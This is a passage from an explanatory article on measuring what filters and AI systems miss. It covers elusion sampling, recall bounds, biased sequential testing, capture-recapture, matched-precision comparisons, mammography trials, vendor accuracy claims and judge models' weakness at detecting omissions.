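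To rule out 50 or more misses among the 49,000 alerts, with δ and β both at 5%, every valid audit needs at least 882 labels on average. An ordinary random sample needs 2,850, and none of the sampled alerts can turn out to be real. A better design could therefore save at most about two-thirds of the labels, though the theorem does not show that any design saves that much. Under any design, the number of labels needed doubles if the number of misses to be ruled out is halved or if the pool is doubled. In opinion polls, a sample of 1,000 works as well for a large country as for a small one because polls estimate a share. An auditor who cares about recall has to put an upper limit on the number of misses, and even a tiny share of a very large pool can be a large number.

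The theorem describes the favourable case in which the filter missed nothing, which real filters seldom achieve. A filter that missed 44 attacks has a recall of 90%, but a sample of 3,000 would contain 2.7 of those attacks on average, and would contain none only about 6% of the time. If the sample contained three, the auditor could guarantee a recall of only 76%. The sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no attacks only if the filter missed three or fewer, which is a recall above 99%. An auditor who wants to show that a good but imperfect filter reaches 89% recall needs a considerably larger sample.

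### Low elusion with poor recall

When relevant items are rare, elusion can be low even though a filter misses many of them, as with the triage agent discussed earlier. Similarly, finding no attacks in the sample of 600 suppressed alerts supports the claim that at least 99.5% of the suppressed alerts were harmless, but the filter could still have missed 244 of 644 attacks.

An elusion target therefore means little until the auditor converts it into a recall target. To show that recall is at least 80%, the auditor has to establish that the filter missed no more than 100 attacks, an elusion of 0.2%. A sample of about 1,470 alerts with no attacks in it would do that. For 95% recall, elusion has to be below 0.043%, which takes an attack-free sample of about 7,000 alerts.

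E-discovery practitioners were slow to absorb this. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, which led to what Yang and colleagues call "an odd fixation on the number 2399". A margin of two percentage points can still leave recall very uncertain. In the alert example, an elusion of 2% would mean 980 missed attacks and a recall of 29%. The true margin is narrower when elusion is close to zero, so finding no missed items in a sample of 2,399 is stronger evidence than the two-point margin implies. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) likewise argue that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents can expose a major failure but give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than the one people quote.

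Only the relevant documents in a sample provide information about recall. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a random sample has to contain about 38,500 documents to include that many. In a stream of 50,000 alerts, that would mean labelling more than three-quarters of them.

### Testing until a sample passes

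When an audit finds misses, developers usually improve the filter and test it again. In e-discovery, a common version is "accept on zero", in which reviewers sample the unread documents and stop if none is relevant. Otherwise, they use the sample as training data and continue until the next test. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, point out that this process is more likely to stop when chance makes the results look better than they are. Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness*, had already described the problem for text classifiers in general.

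In the alert example, a filter that missed 244 attacks has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires a sample of 600 to contain no attacks. Suppose its developers change the filter after every failure, none of the changes helps, and they draw a fresh sample each time. Over ten attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The report on the successful test would look the same as the report on a filter that passed on the first attempt. Changes usually help somewhat, so the risk is often lower, but a reader can't assess it without knowing how many tests came before.

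Lewis and colleagues show the same bias in a simpler case, where every document in a very large collection is relevant and reviewers want to find half of them. The reviewers draw a random sample of 10 documents beforehand and stop once they have reached five of these. The estimated recall is then exactly 50%, but the true recall averages about 45%, because the fifth of ten randomly placed documents lies, on average, 5/11 of the way through the collection.

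Reusing the failed sample makes matters worse, because a filter repaired using the misses it revealed will do well on those items whether or not it has improved elsewhere. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh labels for each new version and allow the old ones to be used only for design. Fresh labels make each test valid on its own, but the risk still adds up over a series of tests, so the auditor has to plan the series to control it. With five planned attempts, each can carry a 1% risk instead of 5%, and each then needs a sample of about 920 alerts with no misses to support the limit that 600 supported before.

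The same correction applies to an auditor who tests several filters and reports the one that passes. To show that elusion is below 1%, a sample of 299 items with no misses is enough for one filter, but ten filters need 528 items each. An auditor testing a single filter with an adjustable threshold can avoid the correction by fixing the target in advance, starting with the setting that surfaces the most, tightening it step by step, and keeping the last setting that passes before the first failure. Each tighter setting hides everything the looser one hid and more, so misses can only rise. The result can then be wrong only if the first setting that truly misses too much passes its test, so every test can allow the full 5% chance of a false pass.

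For reviews that continue until they reach a target, Lewis and colleagues offer a rule that avoids the bias. Before the review, the reviewers obtain a random sample of relevant documents and decide how many of these the review must rediscover before it may stop. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, it must rediscover all 14 documents in a sample of 14, 21 of 22, or 135 of 158. A review that has found less than 80% of the relevant documents has less than a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of having found all 14. Obtaining the sample is the difficult part, because if 1% of the documents are relevant, reviewers have to label about 1,400 random documents to find 14 relevant ones.

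### When the labels are wrong

All these limits assume that the labellers recognise every real alert in the sample. If they recognise at least a share s of the real alerts, the auditor can correct each limit on misses by dividing it by s. With s at 80%, the limit rises from 244 misses to 305, and the guaranteed recall drops from 62% to 57%.

The correction is only as accurate as the value of s, and the proof by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari requires the labellers to be that reliable on every kind of relevant item, not just on average. This is hard to establish for an excluded pool, because an attack that looked harmless to the filter may well look harmless to an analyst. A value of s measured on obvious attacks will therefore be too high. In document review, even experts disagree a good deal. Grossman and Cormack put one expert's recall at about 65% when measured against a second expert's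 judgements, and the recall of a majority vote of three experts at about 75%.

Errors in the other direction are wasteful but safe, because they understate recall. If analysts wrongly call 0.5% of harmless alerts real, a sample of 3,000 from a clean pool will produce about 15 false finds, and the estimate will be 245 misses when there are none. A second person should check every apparent find. False alarms among the surfaced items are unsafe because they inflate recall. If 40 of the 400 confirmed attacks were really harmless, the recall guaranteed by the empty sample of 600 would fall from 62% to 60%.

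Labellers also need to be blind to the filter's decisions, because someone who knows that every alert in a batch was excluded knows what answer to expect. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. They add that no statistical margin can account for the resulting error.

### Misses outside the excluded pool

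Relevant items can also be lost after a filter has surfaced them. In e-discovery, software ranks documents and people read the highest-ranked ones. A reader who wrongly marks a relevant document as irrelevant excludes it just as a low ranking would. An elusion test samples only the documents that nobody read, so it misses these errors.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a trade association for e-discovery specialists, works through a hypothetical case. Out of 5 million documents, reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left 4 million unread. Sampling only the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, which gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling the other two groups as well shows that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant were relevant, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were too.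 Recall is then 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

The numbers are invented, but ACEDS also reports real gaps. In a 2024 study by O'Halloran and colleagues, estimates based on elusion alone were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than those from sampling all three groups in the five instances the article lists. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a sample of the software's discards contained no relevant documents, and the software reported 100% recall. But a blinded expert who labelled a random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. Part of the problem is that an empty sample was reported as 100% instead of as a limit, but Redgrave attributes the gap to documents that contract reviewers had mislabelled.

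This evidence comes from interested parties. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the 2024 study, wrote the 2018 court order that introduced the three-sample protocol. But the arithmetic does not depend on who presents it, and courts have accepted the argument. In lawsuits over assaults on Uber passengers and over the price of insulin, judges rejected proposals to validate a search by elusion alone and required samples from all three groups.

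In the alert example, the equivalent group is the 600 surfaced alerts that analysts closed as harmless. If 5% of them were real, analysts missed another 30 real alerts, and a sample of the 49,000 would never include them. To measure the recall of the whole process, not just the filter, an auditor has to sample those 600 too.

Earlier filters cause the same problem. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, followed by software with 80% and human review with 75%, each measured on the documents that reach it. Together they find only 42% of the relevant documents (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), but a supplier who audits only the software can report 80% recall.

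### An audit of a language model's rejections

Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used excluded-pool sampling on a language model in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of research on the heat that buildings, traffic and people release in cities. Claude Opus 4.7 screened 3,035 records by title and abstract, recommended 513 for inclusion and 2,522 for rejection, and rated its confidence in each decision. People checked the 25 rejections that the model had rated low-confidence.

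Li and colleagues ran the other 2,497 rejections through the same model again, under the same rules. This time it flagged 154 for further review, and 25 of these proved relevant. They then drew a random sample of 150 from the 2,343 records that the model had rejected twice. The sample contained 90 records rejected with high confidence and 60 rejected with medium confidence.

None of the 90 was relevant. The formula for an empty sample gives 1 − 0.05^(1/90), so up to about 3.3% of the high-confidence rejections could still be relevant. (Li and colleagues report about 4%, using a different calculation.) This group contained at most 2,283 records, so it could include up to about 75 missed papers. The screening and its follow-up checks had by then found 533 relevant papers in the search results. If all the misses were in the high-confidence group, recall was at least about 88%. That is respectable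 for a literature review, but weaker than "none of 90" suggests, and Li and colleagues accepted the remaining high-confidence rejections without further checks.

The medium-confidence group shows why the upper limit matters more than the zero. None of the 60 records sampled from it proved relevant either, but nine had looked promising enough to need a closer look. This persuaded the team to go through the rest of the group, where they found 12 relevant papers that they would have missed if they had taken the sample as proof that the group was clean. The two results are consistent, since finding no relevant records in a sample of 60 still allows a relevant share of up to 4.9%. In a group of 500 records with 12 relevant ones, for example, a random sample of 60 would miss all 12 about one time in five.

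Dividing the pool by the model's confidence was sound, because the samples were random within each group and the calculation holds even if the confidence ratings are poor. This method lets an auditor sample more heavily where misses are most likely, but it does not necessarily give a better guarantee for the whole pool. Suppose the auditor in the alert example splits the 49,000 alerts into 4,000 that nearly reached the threshold and 45,000 that did not come close, and samples 300 from each. If neither sample contains a miss and the auditor calculates a separate limit for each group at half the risk, the combined limit is about 599 misses, compared with 244 for a single random sample of 600.

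Li and colleagues found a further 47 papers by following reference lists, because older studies often use different terms and a keyword search was likely to miss some of them. Sampling the model's rejections cannot reveal a paper that the model never received.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates misses from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two detectors examine the same alerts. Detector A finds 80 real attacks, detector B finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. B found 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all attacks, its 60 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

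estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different attacks, so about 8 escaped both. The method requires confirming what the detectors surfaced, but not labeling anything from the excluded pool.

This estimate uses only surfaced items, which cannot by themselves limit how many attacks a filter missed. It therefore also assumes that the detectors are independent, so that B is as likely to find an attack that A missed as one that A found. The data give B's success rate on the attacks A found, but not g, its success rate on the attacks A missed. B found 12 attacks that A missed, so A missed 12/g in all, and the total is 80 + 12/g. The same counts (80 found by A, 60 by B and 48 by both) are consistent with different values of g. If g is 60%, A missed 20 attacks, the total is 100, and 8 escaped both detectors.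 If g is only 20%, A missed 60, the total is 140, and 48 escaped both.

Detectors that fail alike therefore make the estimate too low. Two language models trained on similar text, or two filters built on the same list of known attacks, tend to find the same obvious cases and miss the same unusual ones. Their large overlap looks like evidence that few cases remain. A kind of attack that neither can recognise does not appear in the counts, however common it is. The estimate can also be too high. If B specialises in what A misses and finds 90% of it, the true total is about 93, not the estimated 100.

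The screening comparison by Figalová and colleagues offers a rough check. The review lead and the team of assistants had 212 eligible studies in common, so the formula gives a total of 262 × 260 / 212, or about 321. That is 11 more than the 310 they found between them, and the language models found six that both had missed. The result is reasonably close to the estimate but cannot confirm it, because the pooled key has the gap already described.

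Some versions of capture-recapture estimation allow for items that are harder to find than others. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses one of these to decide when a document review can stop. Chao's estimator is usually read as a lower limit on the total, since items that no detector can find leave no trace.

When two detectors are likely to share blind spots, the method probably underestimates how many items are missing. A high estimate is therefore a credible warning, but a low one offers little reassurance, and the auditor should follow it with a random sample of the items that both detectors rejected.

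## Comparing systems at the same precision or false-alarm rate

Recall alone cannot rank two filters, because a filter that surfaces everything has perfect recall. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) reanalysed how nine language models had screened articles for 24 literature reviews in software engineering. For one review, with 515 relevant articles among 9,695, the model Ministral 8B found all 515 by including every article.

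Most filters score each item and surface those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, also called the detection rate, but also raises the false-alarm rate. These two rates at a given threshold are the filter's operating point, and the operating points for all thresholds form a curve. Lowering the threshold moves a filter along its curve, while a better filter has a higher curve because it detects more at the same false-alarm rate. To distinguish a better filter from a looser threshold, an auditor adjusts the systems to the same precision or false-alarm rate and then compares their recall.

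### A worked example

Suppose two systems filter the same 10,000 items, of which 100 are relevant. System A surfaces 450 items, 90 of them relevant. System B surfaces 125, 75 of them relevant. A has higher recall (90% against 75%) but lower precision (20% against 60%), and it raises 360 false alarms compared with B's 50.

If A's threshold is raised until its precision is also 60%, A surfaces 110 items, 66 of them relevant. B therefore finds nine more relevant items at the same precision. The table adds two other settings for A, with assumed counts.

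| System and setting | Surfaced | Relevant | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original threshold | 450 | 90 | 20% | 3.6% |
| A, at B's workload | 125 | 69 | 55% | 0.57% |
| A, at B's false-alarm rate | 118 | 68 | 58% | 0.51% |
| A, at B's precision | 110 | 66 | 60% | 0.44% |
| B | 125 | 75 | 60% | 0.51% |

B does better whichever way the auditor matches the two systems. This is usual when both filter the same items, because if one system finds more relevant items while surfacing the same number, it must also raise fewer false alarms. But the result holds only near B's setting. If B had to surface 700 items to find 90 relevant ones, A would be better for anyone who needs 90% recall, because A needs to surface only 450. Which system is better can depend on the setting, so auditors should compare them at the setting people will use.

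### What to hold fixed

The right measure to match depends on what the auditor wants to know:

- Matching precision shows how much each system finds when readers will tolerate only a certain share of irrelevant items.
- Matching the false-alarm rate shows how well each system separates relevant items from irrelevant ones, however common the relevant ones are.
- Matching the workload shows how much a team with a fixed amount of reviewing time would find.

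The difference matters when the mix of items changes. Suppose the relevant items in the example fall from 100 to 10 in 10,000, while B works exactly as before. It still detects 75% of them, or 7.5 on average, and raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision falls from 60% to about 13%. A's precision at the stricter threshold also falls to 13%, so comparing the two systems on the same items is still fair, but it would be unfair to compare B's precision here with another system's precision on a stream with a higher share of relevant items.

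Comparing systems at the same workload provides a baseline, since reviewing a random quarter of the items finds about a quarter of the relevant ones. *CT0* (2026) describes a test on 1.59 million security alerts, combined into 47,064 groups, with time to review about a quarter of the groups each hour. The groups chosen by a language model included only 6.0% of those linked to attacks, worse than the roughly 25% expected from a random choice. Ordering the groups by their alert counts captured 42.4%. The model was given only alert signatures and rough counts, so the result is little evidence about models that can investigate an alert.

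Researchers who screen literature often fix recall instead and compare workloads. A common measure is work saved over sampling at 95% recall, which *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) uses. It equals 95% minus the share of records a reviewer has to read, in the model's order, to find 95% of the relevant ones. The saving is zero if the records are in random order and 55% if the reviewer has to read only 40% of them.

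Systems with similar combined scores can create very different workloads. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests agents that investigate security incidents. Its score combines the detection rate with the share of benign alerts that an agent dismisses, and gives detection nine times the weight. The paper estimates that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of benign alerts, for a score of about 0.86. By the same formula, an agent that detects 95% of attacks but dismisses only half of the benign alerts would score 0.87. Where attacks are rare, that agent would send people about twice as many alerts as the analysts do.

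### Systems without a threshold

Matching is harder when a system outputs only yes or no. AIDA, the alert-triage system that Tsegai and colleagues built, caught far more attacks than their five simpler agents. But it also sent analysts more alerts, so it may have caught more only because it escalated more readily.

Their figures make that unlikely. The best of the five agents, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, escalated 134 attack alerts and about one benign one. An auditor could match AIDA's workload of 230 alerts by adding 95 at random from those this agent dismissed, but that would raise its recall only from 60% to about 63%. Escalating every alert that at least one of the five escalated would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts with 143 false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 with 12. An auditor does not need to match two systems when one has both higher recall and fewer false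 alarms.

### A stricter prompt that did not improve detection

Changing a model's instructions can move it along its curve without improving it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with a judge model, a language model that grades text. The judge scored 300 clinical texts from MEDEC, a collection labelled by physicians. Of these texts, 156 contained one error each and 144 contained none. The judge scored every text under two prompts, which were identical except that one also told it to check that the text was complete.

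The completeness instruction raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% (137 to 151 faulty texts), but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9% (76 to 105 clean texts). The judge caught 14 more faulty texts and wrongly flagged 29 more clean ones. When the researchers set the threshold for each prompt so that the judge flagged 10% of the clean texts, it detected 51.3% of the faulty texts with both prompts.

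The areas under the two curves were also close, at 0.800 and 0.811. This area is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen faulty text worse than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The area covers the whole curve, including false-alarm rates far too high for practical use, so the comparison at 10% is more useful for deployment.

All the MEDEC errors are substitutions, in which a wrong statement replaces a correct one, and the judge had no source document to check against. The test therefore shows that the instruction made the judge stricter about everything, but not whether it helps a judge find missing facts. The researchers tested that separately.

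### Breast screening and the cancers found later

A large Swedish trial compared two ways of reading mammograms whose false-alarm rates were equal. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Because radiologists read the examinations in both groups, the trial did not compare AI alone with a radiologist.

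Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group therefore had more cancers found at the same false-alarm rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which reviews the trial, adds that the AI group needed 44% less reading.

Calculating sensitivity requires a count of the cancers that screening missed. Doctors do not examine every woman with a clear mammogram further, so the researchers waited for missed cancers to appear. They counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Screening with AI had itself detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000, so its sensitivity was

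6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

The check covers the whole excluded pool, but it can both overcount and undercount misses. Some interval cancers were not misses. As *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains, a fast-growing cancer may not have been present at screening, and others were present but invisible on a mammogram. Radiologists can review the earlier images to separate these cases. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did so for 429 women in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, classing each original image as a true negative, a false negative or one with minimal signs. The count also omits slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss and then find at the next round. Random assignment helps with both problems, because the two groups should have had similar numbers of fast-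 and slow-growing cancers.

The evidence for fewer misses is weaker than the sensitivity figures suggest. The ratio of interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it does not establish a reduction.

About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. Detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, while the rate of interval cancers was only 0.21 per 1,000 lower with AI. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner is the purpose of the programme. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez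 notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer.

Researchers can also match false-alarm rates deliberately on stored images. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 13,896 examinations, including 1,254 from women with breast cancer. The first radiologist to read each examination had a specificity of 97.6%. With its threshold set to match that specificity, the AI system had a sensitivity of 68.3%, compared with 68.6% for the radiologist. The comparison probably favours the radiologist, since 949 of the cancers were included only because the screening programme's own readers had found them.

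### What "99.93% accuracy" leaves out

The security company Rapid7 advertises its AI alert triage with a figure that does not show how many attacks the system misses. The article *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* also uses the phrase "99.93% benign alert closure rate" in its text. In *Helping us help you* (2025), the company writes that triage "operates with 99.93% accuracy", and a Rapid7 press release uses the phrase "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy". None of these sources defines the figure or gives a detection rate.

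The wordings allow at least three meanings. Suppose that the system receives a million alerts, of which 1,000 come from attacks:

| If 99.93% is the share of | Then the system | And its recall could be |
|---|---|---|
| benign alerts that it closed | sent about 700 benign alerts to analysts | anything from 0% to 100% |
| closed alerts that were benign | closed about 700 attack alerts, if it closed 999,000 alerts | about 30% |
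| all alerts that it classified correctly | made 700 errors of either kind | anything from 30% to 100% |

"Closure rate" fits the top row best, which would make the figure one minus the false-alarm rate, with no information about attacks. "Closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy" could also mean the second row, which would make the figure one minus elusion. The system may well have high recall, but a buyer cannot tell from the published number.

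The size of the test is unclear as well. Rapid7 mentions the figure together with "more than 8 trillion weekly alerts". An error rate of 0.07% on that many alerts would mean 5.6 billion errors a week, so the rate probably describes a much smaller set. It is also unclear who decided which alerts were benign. In its documentation, Rapid7 describes the service as emulating a human analyst and says that experts evaluate the models, but it does not explain how they check the alerts that the system closes.

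A buyer can resolve most of this by asking for all four cells of the two-by-two table, along with the number of confirmed attacks in the test, how many of them the system escalated, and how analysts labelled a random sample of closed alerts. Rapid7 lets customers see which alerts the system closed and why, so they could draw such a sample themselves.

### Choosing thresholds and measuring uncertainty

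To match systems, an auditor has to choose a threshold for each one, and choosing thresholds on the test data partly fits them to chance variation in that data. It is safer to choose each threshold on separate labelled data, freeze it, run the test once, and report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The systems may no longer match exactly, but the reported rates won't be biased by fitting thresholds to the test data.

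Prompts, too, can do worse on data that wasn't used to select them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an automatically rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points above the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points below it on 47 new ones. Thresholds may also fail to carry over to a new kind of data. None of those set on the paper's benchmark worked as intended on notes from commercial AI scribes, so a buyer has to recalibrate on local examples.

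Small tests leave wide margins of error even when the data are separate. If a judge flags 14 of 144 clean texts, its measured false-alarm rate is about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 16%. In the worked example, the intervals are 66% to 82% for B's recall of 75 out of 100 and 56% to 75% for A's recall of 66 out of 100.

When two systems have filtered the same items, auditors can't tell from overlapping intervals which system is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the items on which the systems disagree. Suppose B found 12 relevant items that A missed, and A found 3 that B missed. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. If B alone found 29 and A alone found 20, their totals would still be 75 and 66, but the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 25%. Auditors therefore need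 to keep the results for each item as well as the totals.

Both calculations assume that the items are independent, but related items often aren't. In the alert test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from searching a web server for hidden directories and scanning WordPress for weaknesses, both within one simulated four-day campaign. Only two alerts involved an attempt to gain higher privileges. A narrow interval around recall on those 225 alerts therefore gives little assurance about other attacks. When several items share a source, auditors can resample whole sources instead of single items, as the researchers in the clinical study did with consultations.

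### Scoring language models that screen literature

Literature screening has some of the most detailed recommendations for this kind of comparison, because relevant papers are rare and a missed one may never reach the review. In the reanalysis by Madeyski and colleagues, the model that ranks best for the review with 9,695 articles depends on the measure used. The models are old, but the problem with the measures does not depend on which models are compared.

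| Model | Articles surfaced | Relevant found (of 515) | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 402 | 189 | 94.4% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 620 | 289 | 94.3% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 2,228 | 485 | 81.7% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8,103 | 505 | 21.5% | 0.093 | 0.228 |
| Ministral 8B | 9,695 | 515 | 5.3% | undefined | undefined |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest accuracy but misses 63% of the relevant articles. A model that rejected every article would have been more accurate, at 94.7%.

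The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by measuring how closely the model's decisions correlate with the correct ones. Write TP and FN for the relevant articles that the model surfaced and missed, and FP and TN for the irrelevant ones that it surfaced and excluded. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But MCC gives equal weight to missed articles and needless inclusions, and the model with the highest MCC here misses 44% of the relevant articles. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version that multiplies the numbers of true positives and false negatives by a weight w, usually 10. GPT-4o scores highest on this version and misses 5.8% of the relevant articles.

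The weight w is harder to interpret than it looks, because it is not the number of irrelevant articles a team would read to avoid missing a relevant one. Choosing GPT-4o over GPT-4.1 mini gains 196 relevant articles and adds 1,412 irrelevant ones, or about 7.2 for each relevant one. A team that would not read seven irrelevant articles to gain a relevant one should therefore prefer GPT-4.1 mini. Yet in the 12 reviews where the weighted and unweighted scores chose different models, the switch always came at a weight of 6.4 or lower, and typically at about 2.7. The number of extra irrelevant articles per extra relevant one is easier to interpret and could be reported instead.

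Neither score compares the models at equal workloads, since GPT-4o surfaced more than three times as many articles as GPT-4.1 mini. Most screening prompts ask only for a decision to include or exclude, which gives one operating point, but asking for a rating gives several because the threshold can be varied. In a study by Felizardo and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 rated articles on a scale. For one review, it found 113 of 148 relevant articles with 27 false inclusions at a threshold of 5, and 128 with 68 false inclusions at a threshold of 4.

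Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on screening with language models. Seventeen reported accuracy, only three reported MCC and seven gave complete counts. Their main recommendations are to:

- report all four counts for every model, prompt and review, along with the share of relevant papers lost;
- justify the relative cost of a miss and a false inclusion, and show whether the ranking changes under other costs;
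- count a paper the model could not classify as surfaced, because a person will have to read it;
- guard against the model having seen the finished review in its training data;
- before using a model on a new review, set the largest acceptable loss, test the model on a random sample, and return the work to people or revise the prompt if the loss is too high.

They also advise against confidence intervals based on the binomial distribution, arguing that abstracts are not independent of one another. That is a fair objection to generalising from one review to others. It has less force when the auditor draws a random sample from a single collection to learn about the rest, because random sampling itself justifies the calculation.

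There is no agreed minimum for recall. Madeyski and colleagues give a lower confidence limit of 80% as an example, and two of the papers they examined aim for 95%. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy at the health-evidence organisation Cochrane, surveyed 92 people on the question. In *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (2025), she describes how correct such work should be as uncertain. Cochrane co-leads RAISE, an international effort to write guidance on responsible AI use in evidence reviews. As Flemyng presents that guidance, acceptable performance depends on how much harm an error could do and how closely people oversee the tool. A model that decides alone on each paper therefore needs higher recall than one whose rejections a person will check.

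## Finding missing facts and dropped caveats in written output

To find what a summary leaves out, someone has to compare it with its source, because there is no pool of excluded items for an auditor to sample. Developers often give that job to a judge model. Judge models are good at detecting false statements but poor at detecting omissions. They do better when the auditor gives them a list of specific facts to look for instead of asking whether anything is missing.

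### Why models overlook what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the problem. Models received a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and were asked to list the missing lines. A short program could do this by comparing the two versions line by line. The documents were poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub. Scores combined precision and recall, so a model could not do well by listing the whole document. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models tested, averaging 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on code.

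Models find added text much more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The same models scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code when lines were missing.

Fu and colleagues trace the difference to attention, which most language models use to pick out relevant parts of their input. Each piece of text has a "key", a kind of index entry, and the model gives more weight to pieces whose keys match its current query. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no keys for attention to match. To test this explanation, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

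The result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 64.9% on code, so something else must also make the task hard.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model, has largely solved two of the three parts. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a format that makes benchmarks easier to reproduce, reports a rerun in which the model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code, it scored 44.7% with the original prompt and 23.4% with a more general one. The errors on code were mostly false alarms. With the original prompt, the model found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing.

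These scores come from a second attempt, in which the researchers split the work into smaller batches because the first had gone wrong on long prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet is also no longer a recent model. The leaderboard on the website for AbsenceBench, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has only 14 models and the same top score.

Even a perfect score on AbsenceBench would reveal little about how well a model can audit summaries. The benchmark's copies repeat the original word for word except for the gaps, whereas a summary rewords its source and leaves most of it out on purpose. Fu and colleagues caution that a model could solve their benchmark and still handle omissions badly.

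*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on a task closer to an auditor's, reviewing lists of acceptable answers, some of which lacked correct answers or contained wrong ones. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters found missing answers only 10–15% of the time, although they proposed about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. A frontier model appeared better at finding gaps because it proposed more additions. On lists whose full membership was known, it detected missing answers at a rate indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate, but it detected wrongly included answers at a rate well above that. An auditor who asks a model whether an answer key is complete would face the same weakness.

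### Building notes with a known omission

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, measures the problem in clinical notes. Its researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. To get pairs of notes that differed in one known fact, they needed a reliable record of what each consultation had established.

Clinicians' own notes, the obvious answer key for checking an AI system's notes, have gaps too. The researchers had a model check 98 of them, from two public collections of simulated consultations, against the transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy important enough to affect the patient's care or how a reader understood the case, with an average of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. Missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies in the British notes, including minor ones. The checker was strict and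 the British notes are brief by design, so the counts probably exaggerate how poor the notes are. But if these notes were the answer key, an AI system would not be marked down for leaving out the same facts as the clinician.

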